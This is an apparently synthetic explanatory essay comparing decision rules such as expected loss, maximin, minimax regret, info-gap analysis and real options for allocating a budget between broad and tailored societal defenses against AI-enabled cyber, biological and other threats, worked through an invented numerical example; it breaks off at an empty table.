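# Robust decision methods for choosing between broad and tailored AI defenses

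## Broad and tailored defenses, and why the choice is hard

Defense against AI-enabled threats means limiting the harm that people can do with capable AI systems, or that such systems can cause by accident, once those systems are widely used. The threats include cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, biological attacks, and election manipulation with synthetic media. Most defenses cost money well before anyone knows which of these will happen, and no budget covers everything.

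A government with one such budget can pay for faster software patching, offline backups, clean indoor air and staff who know how to manage a crisis. Or it can pay for a detector that recognizes one kind of attack and a vaccine against one pathogen. The first package helps somewhat against many threats, including a few nobody has thought of yet. The second helps a lot if the forecast behind it is right. The government can also mix the two, but it still has to decide in what proportion.

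A *broad defense* reduces harm from many threats, including some nobody has forecast. A *tailored defense* is built for one forecast threat and is strong against it but weak against others. These are two ends of a scale. In cybersecurity, backups are near the broad end because they help a hospital recover from ransomware, a botched update or a flooded server room, while a filter that recognizes the code of one malware family is near the tailored end. In biology, clean indoor air slows the spread of any airborne germ, while a vaccine against a single strain protects against that strain and perhaps its close relatives. Against false information, a system that tracks where images and recordings come from helps no matter which tool a forger used, while a detector trained on the output of one voice-cloning program may be useless against another.

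Most measures fall somewhere between broad and tailored, and even a broad measure covers only some set of threats. Clean air, for example, does not protect anyone from poisoned water. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) recommends building resilience because it does not depend on listing failures in advance, but also states that resilience is always resilience to a given threat. Both claims can be true, but together they mean that anyone who calls a measure broad should say which threats it covers.

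Broad defenses are usually weaker against a given threat than defenses tailored to it. A vaccine, for example, exploits a particular feature of a particular pathogen, which an air filter cannot do. Suppose that a broad defense removes a share *b* of the harm whichever threat comes, and that a tailored defense at the same cost removes a larger share *t* if the forecast threat comes and nothing otherwise. If all the threats would do equal damage, the tailored defense does better on average only when the probability that the forecast is right exceeds *b*/*t*. A tailored defense three times as strong as the broad one therefore needs a forecast with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. This comparison would settle the choice if people agreed on the probability and both strengths, but for AI threats all three are in dispute.

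### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Broad and tailored defenses can each stop an attack or limit the damage afterwards. A framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) helps to show why. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. AI companies can intervene at the first two steps by training a model to refuse certain requests or by restricting who gets access. The paper focuses on the other three. It calls measures there *adaptation*, meaning changes in society that reduce the damage while AI capabilities and their spread stay as they are.

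Adaptive measures come in three kinds, one for each remaining step. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly. *Defense*, in the narrow sense of this framework, reduces the chance or size of the initial harm when the use happens. *Remedy* limits what follows from the initial harm. The framework's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails written for particular victims. A company can make its employees' contact details hard to find (avoidance), train its staff to spot the emails (defense), or keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less to a buyer (remedy).

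Bernardi and colleagues give examples of both broad and tailored measures at every stage. They do not sort the measures by breadth themselves, but the examples are easy enough to sort that way.

| Stage | Toward the broad end | Toward the tailored end |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Credible punishment for harmful uses; better detection of intruders in critical systems | Proof-of-humanity checks against bot accounts; hiding staff contact details from phishers |
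| Defend | Letting very few staff see sensitive information; finding and patching software flaws | Tools that warn of suspected phishing emails; detectors of AI-made content |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the power grid | Rerunning a manipulated election; false documents among files worth stealing |

The placement of some entries is debatable, since a content detector is tailored compared with a hospital generator but fairly broad compared with a tool that catches one forger. The general pattern still holds, and it matters because much policy writing ties breadth to recovery. The OECD's *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats* (2019) contrasts risk management, which prepares a system for a given threat before the event, with resilience, which concerns how the system behaves afterward. It calls resilience "threat agnostic" because planners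 assume that some threat will come and do not try to identify it. *Resilience first* (2025), from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also recommends resilience because specific threats are increasingly hard to predict. Neither argument justifies putting all the money for broad defenses into recovery, because limiting access to sensitive files is about as threat-agnostic as a generator and works before the damage is done.

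There is also an argument for spending less on absorbing harm. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found risk and resilience approaches comparably suitable, since threats are rarely completely unknown and planners can usually make use of the little information they have. He used AI as an example of a threat for which lowering the probability may achieve more than raising resilience. This is a serious point about catastrophes that would leave nobody to recover, because backups would then be useless. It has much less force against fraud or a regional blackout. Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI systems, not a replacement for them.

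*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how prepared a country is. The framework, SCAF, groups indicators under three headings. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible, such as its reliance on digital services or the health of its population. *Coping capacity* covers resources for the immediate aftermath of a shock, including emergency services, the rate at which organizations install patches, and stockpiles of medical countermeasures. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term policies, such as training cybersecurity workers or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The prototype covers cyber and chemical-biological risks, and adds cross-cutting indicators such as tax revenue and the impartiality of public services. Gandhi and colleagues considered a category for loss of control over AI but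 left it out because the definitions were not yet good enough to support measurement.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. This pointed to some gaps, including in stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's own adherence to good cybersecurity practice. Without an agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries, they could not say whether Australia's preparedness was adequate, and they did not attempt an overall score. The more serious limitation for a budget decision is that the framework lists capacities without estimating how much harm another million dollars spent on any of them would prevent.

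Simons and colleagues have since adapted SCAF to companies that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks) and applied it to Microsoft's public documents. They warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword, noting that technology companies already use it in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Their concern is reasonable because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence on how well most measures work in an AI context. The strength of the broad option is therefore also partly a guess, so treating broad defense as the safe choice by default would be a mistake.

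### Deep uncertainty and best-guess planning

Ordinary risk is uncertainty that people can measure. Nobody knows who will crash a car next year, but insurers have enough records to calculate how many people will. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this from uncertainty that no one can reliably quantify. The modern version of the second kind is *deep uncertainty*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined as a situation in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the models, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), uses this definition to explain why long-lived investments cause such trouble.

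All three kinds of disagreement arise over AI. Experts can dispute how much an AI system would help an amateur attacker (the model), how likely an attack is in the next five years (the probability), and how to weigh a small chance of mass death against ongoing fraud (the value). More data might eventually settle the dispute about probability, but it would not settle the one about value.

The usual way to plan is to agree on a forecast first and act on it second. *Best-guess planning* means choosing the plan that does best if the most likely forecast is right. There is nothing foolish about this where forecasts are good. Kalra and colleagues illustrate what happens elsewhere with the question of whether to protect New Orleans against category 5 hurricanes, at a cost of about $20 billion. The benefit is the flood damage that the system would prevent, which an analyst estimates as

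*B* = Σ *pₙ* · *dₙ* / (1 + *δ*)ⁿ

where *pₙ* is the probability of such a hurricane in year *n*, *dₙ* the damage it would do, and *δ* the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. With a probability of 1 in 500 a year and damage of about $25 billion, the benefit comes to $1.3 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent and $6 billion at 3 percent. The project looks hopeless. But suppose that the probability rises fivefold over the century, which was within the range of estimates at the time. The benefit at 3 percent is then $23 billion, and the project pays. A higher estimate of the damage takes it to $46 billion. Side effects, such as people moving into the protected area, could halve or double the result, so that the defensible answers run from $0.6 billion to $92 billion.

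Best-guess planning can end in deadlock. Each party knows that the assumptions determine the answer, so it argues for the ones that favor the project it already wanted, and people who met to discuss flood walls end up debating discount rates. Similarly, an AI defense agency could be unable to fund anything until its advisers agree on which attack will come first.

The other failure is that people agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Kalra and colleagues call the resulting decisions *brittle*, meaning that they are the best available under one set of assumptions but perform poorly, sometimes disastrously, under others. People are prone to this failure because they trust their predictions too much. For example, actual US growth fell outside economists' 90 percent ranges in six years out of 18. Optimizing a plan for one future offers little protection, because it doesn't show how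 the plan would do in another.

When nobody is sure which forecast is right, a defender of ordinary analysis can assign each a subjective probability and take the average. Kalra and colleagues give the example of a one-third chance that the hurricane risk stays the same and a two-thirds chance that it rises. They object that there is no strong method for choosing such probabilities without a precedent, and that the answer can depend on the least likely and worst possibilities, which people know least about. This shows that averaging cannot settle a dispute among people who disagree about the weights, but it doesn't refute averaging. A planner who buys the vaccine has still acted as though the forecast were likely enough to justify it, whether or not anyone wrote down a number.

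AI threats make best-guess planning harder in three further ways. First, Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI capabilities may create new problems faster than society can put solutions in place. Second, experts disagree widely. The post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* links one dispute, over whether to release AI models freely or restrict them, to the difficulty of telling whether skills like finding software flaws favor attackers or defenders. Third, attackers react, so a strong defense against the forecast attack gives them a reason to choose a different attack.

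### The methods and the evidence for them

Several methods let people compare plans without first agreeing on a forecast. Most start with a set of *futures*, each one a way the world may turn out.

- *Maximin* is the rule that picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad.
- *Minimax regret* is the rule that picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where *regret* is the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would have had there.
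- *Info-gap analysis* measures how wrong the best estimate can be before a plan misses a required result.
- *Robust decision making*, or RDM, is a method in which analysts test plans by simulation over many futures, find where they fail and revise them.
- *Real options* analysis puts a value on a paid-for ability, without obligation, to take a costly step later.
- An *adaptive pathway* is a planned sequence of measures with conditions for moving from one to the next.

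Real options analysis fits least well among these methods. Kalra and colleagues class it with the traditional methods because the analyst still needs agreed probabilities to value an option.

Full applications of these methods to AI defense are still rare, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, and what it can establish depends on its type. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, which may not hold for AI. Simulations can reveal conditions under which a plan fails, but only if someone thought to include those conditions. Experiments and crisis exercises show how people choose, though without real stakes. Measurements of real defenses are the most direct evidence of their strength, but they cover only past attacks. Forecasting records can help a planner judge how much weight to give a threat forecast. Government practice shows that an agency can use a method to reach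 a decision, but it seldom shows that the decision was better, because no one can observe how the rejected plan would have done.

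## What the decision rules recommend, worked through one example

Suppose an agency can spend its defense budget in one of four ways. It can buy a broad package of backups, clean indoor air and crisis staff. It can buy defenses tailored to a large AI-enabled cyberattack, or defenses tailored to a pathogen designed with AI assistance. Or it can split the money evenly between the broad package and the cyber defenses. The table gives the loss that remains under each plan in three futures. The numbers are invented and could represent billions of dollars of damage.

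| Plan | Large AI-enabled cyberattack | AI-assisted pathogen | Unforeseen threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Cyber-tailored | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Bio-tailored | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Mixed | 22 | 66 | 72 |

All four plans cost the same, so only the losses matter. Averaging the losses of the broad and cyber-tailored plans gives 25, 70 and 75. The mixed plan does slightly better because early spending reduces losses the most. The first backups go to hospitals and power companies, and the last go to organizations that would have coped without them.

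One plan *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated plan. None of the four plans in this example is dominated, so all four remain. The economist Charles Manski points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that choosing among the remaining plans is the hard part.

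### Expected loss

A plan's *expected loss* is the average of its losses, weighted by the probability of each future. Let *p* be the probability of the cyberattack, and split the rest equally between the other two futures. The expected losses are:

- Broad: 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 10*p*
- Cyber-tailored: 10*p* + 95(1 − *p*) = 95 − 85*p*
- Bio-tailored: 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 20*p*
- Mixed: 22*p* + 69(1 − *p*) = 69 − 47*p*

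The broad plan has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 0.51, the mixed plan from there to about 0.68, and the cyber-tailored plan above that. Without the mixed plan, the switch from broad to cyber-tailored would come at 0.60. That threshold doesn't depend much on the equal split of the remaining probability. It would be 0.57 if the pathogen took all of that probability and 0.63 if the unforeseen threat did.

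Minimizing expected loss can lead to a different choice than best-guess planning. If *p* is 0.4 and the other two futures have probability 0.3 each, the cyberattack is still the most likely future, so a best-guess planner chooses the cyber-tailored plan. That plan has an expected loss of 61, compared with 46 for the broad plan.

The expected-loss rule is hard to fault when people agree on *p*. But suppose one adviser puts *p* at 0.45 and another at 0.75. The first wants the broad plan and the second wants the cyber-tailored one, and each estimates that the other's choice would add 11.25 to the expected loss. Each also estimates that the mixed plan would add only about 2.4. The mixed plan is therefore a decent compromise, but the rule doesn't require people with different probabilities to compromise.

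### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin and minimax regret need no probabilities. Under maximin, the agency looks only at each plan's worst loss, which is 50 for broad, 72 for mixed and 100 for each tailored plan. It therefore picks the broad plan.

Because maximin considers only each plan's worst case, it can lead to silly choices. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe the problem of a single disaster in which every option does badly. If we add a fourth future to the table, a collapse in which the cyber-tailored plan loses 199 and every other plan loses 200, maximin now picks the cyber-tailored plan. That choice saves 1 in a disaster that no plan can prevent, but forgoes savings of 40 and 50 in the pathogen and unforeseen futures. This matters for AI defense because some of the futures people discuss are catastrophes in which backups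 and vaccines would make little difference.

Minimax regret avoids this by comparing plans within each future. If *L*(*c*, *s*) is the loss under plan *c* in future *s*, the regret is

*R*(*c*, *s*) = *L*(*c*, *s*) − min over all plans *d* of *L*(*d*, *s*)

The best available losses in the original three futures are 10, 20 and 50. Subtracting them from each row gives the regrets.

| Plan | Cyberattack | Pathogen | Unforeseen threat | Largest regret |
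|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Cyber-tailored | 0 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Bio-tailored | 70 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Mixed | 12 | 46 | 22 | 46 |

Minimax regret also recommends the broad plan, whose largest regret is 30. Including the fourth future would not change this, because no plan could have a regret above 1 there.

Anderson and Zachary checked whether minimax regret also does better than maximin on average. They used problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, and drew each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. The lowest average any rule could reach is 0.325, so ignoring the probabilities added only 0.004 to minimax regret's average cost. But these random problems included no rare disasters, and the two scenarios really were equally likely.

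The two rules also treat hedging differently. Manski considers a planner who must choose between two medical treatments and can give each to a share of the population. Under maximin, the planner still gives everyone the same treatment, while under minimax regret the planner divides the population, because this limits the damage from either possible mistake. The rules differ in the same way if the agency can divide its money freely between broad and cyber-tailored defenses. If losses change in proportion to the money moved, putting a share *f* in cyber-tailored defenses gives a regret of 30(1 − *f*) if the cyberattack comes and 50*f* if the unforeseen threat does. Minimax regret selects *f* = 0.375, where the two regrets are equal and the largest regret is as small as possible, at 18.75. Maximin would leave *f* at zero, since every dollar moved raises the loss from the unforeseen threat.

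The pathogen scenario did not affect that split. Its regret at *f* = 0.375 is only 15, and the split would have been the same if that regret were somewhat higher. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that when a plan consists of *n* quantities that the planner can vary continuously, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. They conclude that planners who use these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. This is a serious limitation for AI defense, because whoever writes the list of futures may in effect make the decision.

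### How an unchosen plan can change the decision

Now suppose that the supplier of the bio-tailored plan withdraws. This changes the agency's choice, even though it was not going to choose that plan. The lowest available loss from the pathogen rises from 20 to 50, so the largest regret falls from 46 to 22 for the mixed plan, while it stays at 30 for the broad plan. Under minimax regret, the agency now chooses the mixed plan. If it then drops the cyber-tailored plan too, it returns to the broad plan, whose largest regret is now 18, against 22 for the mixed plan.

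Switches like these violate a condition called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which adding or removing an option that nobody would choose should not change the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. Maximin satisfies the condition, because a plan's worst loss is the same regardless of the other options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows the same contrast when beliefs are a range of probabilities: removing one of four actions changes which of the others a regret minimizer will accept, but it cannot change which of them someone who maximizes the lowest expected utility will accept.

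It is odd for a planner to prefer the broad plan to the mixed one, then switch on learning that a vaccine they weren't going to buy is unavailable. A practical objection is that menu dependence lets people game the decision. Anderson and Zachary warn of this when a planner chooses among projects from several firms. In the example, a company that sells the broad package could win the contract by getting someone to propose a bio-tailored plan. This decoy would only have to keep the loss from the pathogen below 36, however badly it did in the other two futures. Comparing plans two at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the regret rule can then produce a cycle in which each plan beats the next.

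Manski (2019) replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that obeying the condition is not a virtue in itself, and points out that breaking it never leads a planner to choose a dominated plan. He also argues that maximum regret is worth knowing because it measures how much a planner's ignorance of the true future can reduce the quality of the decision. This helps explain the switch in the example. With the bio-tailored plan on offer, an agency that knew a pathogen was coming could have cut its loss to 20. Without that plan, it could have cut its loss only to 50, so not knowing adds less to its loss.

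Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this condition, adding a plan that is not strictly the best in any future cannot change the choice among the existing ones. The bio-tailored plan is strictly the best against the pathogen, so adding it can change the choice. Manski's reply seems good enough when the menu contains all the agency's options. It is much weaker when interested parties write the menu, so an agency that uses minimax regret should at least decide what belongs on it before anyone sees the scores.

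Even an honest agency has to decide whether a plan that is no longer available should still count. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) show that when decisions are made in stages, people who keep forgone options in the comparison do not reverse their earlier plans, provided they learn nothing new in the meantime. An agency that did this would keep calculating regret against the withdrawn bio-tailored plan and stay with the broad plan. Once new information arrives, keeping forgone options is necessary to prevent reversals but no longer sufficient.

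### Info-gap robustness

Planners who cannot agree on one value of *p* may still agree on a range, although they may disagree about that too. If they do agree, they can apply maximin to expected losses across the range. For a range of 0.6 to 0.8, the worst expected loss is 44 for both the broad and the cyber-tailored plan and 40.8 for the mixed plan, so they choose the mixed plan.

Info-gap analysis does without a fixed range. The largest error in the best estimate that a plan can tolerate is its robustness. Ben-Haim (2010), the engineer who developed the method, recommends choosing the plan with the most of it. If the best estimate of *p* is 0.7, the required loss is *r* and *E*(*c*, *p*) is the expected loss of plan *c*, the robustness function is

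α̂(*c*, *r*) = max { α ≥ 0 : *E*(*c*, *p*) ≤ *r* for every possible *p* within α of 0.7 }

The broad, mixed and cyber-tailored plans all do worse as *p* falls, so the worst case within an error of α is *p* = 0.7 − α. For the broad plan, this gives an expected loss of 50 − 10(0.7 − α), or 43 + 10α. Setting that equal to *r* gives a robustness of (*r* − 43)/10. The same steps give (*r* − 36.1)/47 for the mixed plan and (*r* − 35.5)/85 for the cyber-tailored plan. The bio-tailored plan is excluded because its expected loss is 74 at the best estimate.

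| Required loss | Broad | Mixed | Cyber-tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | misses | misses | 0.01 |
| 40 | misses | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 44 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 46 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

"Misses" means the plan fails the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right. The curves for the broad and cyber-tailored plans cross at a required loss of 44, where each tolerates an error of 0.1. Of these two, the cyber-tailored plan is better for stricter requirements and the broad plan for looser ones. But the mixed plan is more robust than either for requirements from about 36.8 to 44.9. At a required loss of 50, the broad plan succeeds whatever *p* is.

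So info-gap analysis recommends broad defenses only to an agency that can accept moderate losses, because they protect it if the forecast is wrong. An agency with a demanding target has to rely on the forecast and choose the cyber-tailored plan, because only that plan could reach the target. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, treats this as a general feature of decisions under severe uncertainty, where the right choice between a modest, familiar option and a promising but uncertain one depends on what the decision-maker needs. That is sensible, but much of the argument then becomes about what loss is acceptable, and people may disagree about that just as strongly as they did about *p*.

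### The dispute over info-gap

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued for years that the method is unfit for its purpose. One of his two main objections in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) is that the analysis is local. It moves outward from the best estimate until the plan fails and ignores everything beyond that point, yet the method is meant for cases where the estimate is poor and the truth may be far from it. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012), he makes the same complaint about a much older measure, the *radius of stability*, which he regards as the same thing under another name.

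Sniedovich's second objection is that info-gap is a form of maximin and therefore not new. In the maximin version, the planner chooses a plan and an error α together, and the pair scores α if the plan meets the requirement everywhere within that error and zero otherwise. Maximizing the worst score gives exactly the info-gap answer. Sniedovich also found a 2003 conference paper, co-written by Ben-Haim, that describes the calculation at each level of error as a search for the worst possible performance. In his later books, Ben-Haim denies that info-gap is a worst-case analysis.

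Ben-Haim replies to the first objection that the method does not assume the estimate is right or nearly right. It uses a family of ranges that grow without limit, unless the quantity itself is bounded, as a probability is. He accepts that a different estimate will usually lead to a different decision.

Ben-Haim answers the second objection by showing that maximin and info-gap can recommend different plans. Suppose the agency believes its estimate of *p* could be off by as much as 0.3, so that *p* might be as low as 0.4. The worst expected losses are then 46 for the broad plan, 50.2 for the mixed plan and 61 for the cyber-tailored plan, so maximin recommends the broad plan. But if the agency needs a loss of no more than 40, the broad plan meets that limit only when the cyberattack is certain. Info-gap recommends the mixed plan, which meets the limit if the estimate is off by no more than 0.08.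 Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by supposing that the planner believed in a suitable range of error, but he argues that planners can't adjust their own beliefs to make that description fit.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but Ben-Haim is right that an info-gap planner does not behave as if following maximin in its usual sense. This part of their dispute is mostly about what the word "maximin" should cover, so an agency choosing between defenses need not resolve it.

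The objection about poor estimates matters more, though how much depends on the plans. The broad, mixed and cyber-tailored plans all fail when *p* is too low. If the loss must be no more than 44, the mixed plan succeeds whenever *p* is at least 0.53, while the other two need *p* to be at least 0.60. The ranking would therefore be the same for any best estimate above 0.60. The mixed plan is also at least as likely as the others to meet the requirement, whatever anyone believes about *p*. This is a simple case of what Ben-Haim calls a proxy theorem, a proof that under particular conditions a more robust plan is more likely to succeed.

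The choice between the two tailored plans is different, because the cyber-tailored plan fails when *p* is too low and the bio-tailored plan fails when it is too high. To keep the loss at or below 70, the cyber-tailored plan needs *p* to be at least 0.29, and the bio-tailored plan needs it to be at most 0.50. The bio-tailored plan is more robust if the best estimate of *p* is 0.35, and the cyber-tailored plan is more robust if it is 0.45. Few people could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other. Sniedovich's criticism is correct here, because the result mainly reflects the planner's initial guess.

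*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who shares part of this concern. He asked what justifies resting the analysis on a single estimate that may be badly biased, and added that the way an analyst measures distance from the estimate is also likely to affect the result. If the planner in the example has to compare errors in *p* with errors in the losses, it would matter whether errors in *p* are measured in percentage points or as a fraction of the estimate.

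Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial investors follow info-gap strategies, and argues that competition would have eliminated those who bet badly. This is weak support for using the method against rare attacks, because foragers and investors make many similar bets and learn from the results, which an agency preparing for its first AI-assisted pathogen cannot do.

### Robust satisficing

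Info-gap belongs to a family of rules called *robust satisficing*. To *satisfice*, economist Herbert Simon's term, is to look for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible. A robust satisficer prefers the plan that is good enough across the widest range of futures or probabilities. Researchers who use RDM often recommend some version of this rule, and the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examined whether it is defensible as a rule for rational choice in *Tough enough?* (2020).

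Mogensen and Thorstad first ask what could support the rule. If it is a rule of thumb, it needs a record of good results, but the methods are too young to have one and many of the decisions play out over decades. The case for the rule therefore has to rest on argument. The central argument is that the best plan under one's favorite probabilities may be brittle. The philosopher John Broome argues instead that climate planners should estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad find the brittleness objection to his approach intuitive, and they think it also counts against rules such as maximin over a range of probabilities, which let the most extreme estimate decide.

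But "the widest range" requires some way of measuring width, which may bring probabilities back in. Suppose the agency calls a loss of 30 or less good enough and counts the futures in which each plan passes. The broad plan passes in none, and the other three pass in one each. If an analyst then splits the pathogen future into a virus future and a bacterium future, with the same losses in both, the bio-tailored plan passes in two and wins, although nobody has learned anything about the world. Counting futures gives each of them the same weight, much as if they were equally likely.

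Mogensen and Thorstad consider a defense for planners who count probability estimates instead of futures. These planners can deny that any one of the estimates is the correct one, in which case a measure of how many estimates favor a plan is not itself a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing people will find this. Planners who count futures can't use the defense, because exactly one future will happen.

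They then compare the rule to an election in which each probability estimate is a voter. A rule that counts the estimates under which a plan is best works like ordinary plurality voting and has the same problem with split votes. If 60 percent of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, the combination wins. But if two versions of the combination are on the ballot, each may get 30 percent, and the tax wins with 40. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't take votes from each other.

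This works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. RDM researchers usually define it by regret, which makes the result depend again on which plans are available. If the agency accepts any regret up to 30, the broad plan passes in all three futures and the mixed plan in two. Without the bio-tailored plan, the mixed plan also passes in all three and ties with the broad plan. With a fixed limit on losses, removing the bio-tailored plan would not change how the other plans score. Defenders of regret usually argue that officials want choices that will not look foolish afterward compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding split votes. They also argue that a fixed limit suits catastrophes better, because an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if no available plan could have prevented it.

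Their support for the rule is therefore qualified. A planner who accepts any good-enough plan might choose a dominated one, so they suggest using robust satisficing to screen plans and other grounds to choose among those that pass. They also note that approval voting beats plurality voting but may not beat every other method, including some with no threshold for acceptability. For AI defense, a fixed limit is clearly appealing when the aim is to keep hospitals running or deaths below some number. It is less useful when every plan passes or every plan fails.

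### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian, who expresses uncertainty as probabilities, can object that none of these rules really avoids using them. On this view, an agency that picks the broad plan over the mixed one behaves as if *p* were below about 0.51, and it would do better to state that number so others can check it. The objection draws on a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. As Anderson and Zachary summarize it and its successors, people whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking axioms must act as though they had a set of probabilities and maximized expected utility. Any rule that does not imply such probabilities must break one of the axioms. A Bayesian can explain even maximin this way, as the behavior of someone so averse to risk that the worst case outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is.

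Choices do have implications, but they reveal less about beliefs than the objection claims. A single choice of the broad plan fits every value of *p* below 0.51 and many ways of dividing the rest, so it doesn't reveal a particular belief. A series of choices may not fit any probabilities. The minimax-regret agency chose broad over mixed when the bio-tailored plan was available and mixed over broad when it was not. A fixed set of probabilities can produce both choices only if it makes the two plans exactly equal. The Bayesian can fairly reply that this is what is wrong with minimax regret, but the complaint is then that the agency broke an axiom, and Manski has already given a reason to doubt that the axiom is binding.

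Manski also questions whether the theorem can help someone who has yet to decide. In Savage's theory, the probabilities are mathematical constructs derived from a pattern of hypothetical choices, and they need not describe anything in the world. The theorem shows that a consistent person can be represented as having some value of *p*, but it doesn't determine whether an agency should use 0.3 or 0.7, which is what the agency needs to know. Declining to choose a value is also different from treating all values as equally likely. Ben-Haim notes that an info-gap range is compatible with infinitely many probability distributions and doesn't favor any of them.

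The implied probabilities are still useful as a check. If everyone at the agency privately thinks *p* is above 0.8, a rule that recommends the broad plan leaves out something they know, and they should want a very good reason to follow it. The check can also narrow the argument over probabilities. Advisers who disagree about whether *p* is 0.75 or 0.9 don't need to resolve it, since the cyber-tailored plan has the lowest expected loss either way. A disagreement between 0.45 and 0.55 does matter, because the plan with the lowest expected loss changes between those values.

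## Models of waiting and staging: real options

So far, the agency has had to commit its whole budget at once. It could also build some defenses now and decide on others later, when it knows more about which threat is coming. Real options analysis estimates the value of that flexibility.

Delaying a step has value only under three conditions. The step must be costly to reverse, since otherwise the agency could take it now and undo it later. The agency must expect to learn something that could change its decision. It must also have enough time to act once it learns this. If a countermeasure takes two years to build, a warning six months before the attack comes too late to build it.

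The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the basic argument in 1974 about developing wild land. Development cannot be undone, so a planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should sometimes leave it alone even if development looks slightly better on current estimates. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to companies that cannot recover what they spend. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarizes the lesson of this literature as being that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected profit before it commits, because the ability to wait is valuable.

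### A staged plan

Suppose the agency buys the broad package and pays another 3 to keep a cyber countermeasure ready for completion. If a warning comes in time, it finishes the countermeasure, and the loss from the cyberattack falls from 40 to 20, including the cost of finishing. The 3 is lost in every future, so the totals are 23 for the cyberattack and 53 for each of the other two futures. If the cyberattack has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the expected loss is

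0.6 × 23 + 0.2 × 53 + 0.2 × 53 = 35.0

The mixed plan has an expected loss of 40.8 at the same odds, and the broad and cyber-tailored plans each have an expected loss of 44. The staged plan does better than the mixed plan because it loses much less when the forecast is wrong. Compared with the broad plan, the mixed plan loses 16 more to a pathogen and 22 more to an unforeseen threat, while the staged plan loses only 3 more to either.

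The option can also settle some disagreements. If *p* is again the probability of the cyberattack, the staged plan has an expected loss of 53 − 30*p*, which is the lowest of the five plans for any *p* between 0.15 and about 0.76. The two advisers who put *p* at 0.45 and 0.75 wanted different plans before, but both would now choose this one.

This assumes that the warning comes in time. If it comes too late with probability *q*, the agency pays the 3 and still loses 40 to the attack. The expected loss at the original odds is then 35 + 12*q*, so staging beats the mixed plan if *q* is below about 0.48 and the broad plan if *q* is below 0.75. The adviser who puts *p* at 0.75 would go back to the cyber-tailored plan once *q* passed 0.05. The advisers may therefore end up disagreeing about *q* instead of *p*.

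If the fee of 3 for keeping the option is annual, three payments raise the expected loss to 41, slightly above the mixed plan's.

Maximin and minimax regret both favor the broad plan over the staged one, because the staged plan's worst loss is 53 instead of 50 and its largest regret is 33 instead of 30. Choosing the broad plan makes the loss 3 lower in the futures where the option is useless and 17 higher in the future where the option works. This seems like a poor trade unless the cyberattack is very unlikely. If the bio-tailored plan were unavailable, minimax regret would favor the staged plan, which is another case of the menu dependence described earlier.

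### What keeps an option open

An agency has to create its own option on a cyber countermeasure by paying in advance for things that shorten the work left to do after a warning, since such options aren't traded.

| What the agency pays for | What it avoids after a warning | How the option lapses |
|---|---|---|
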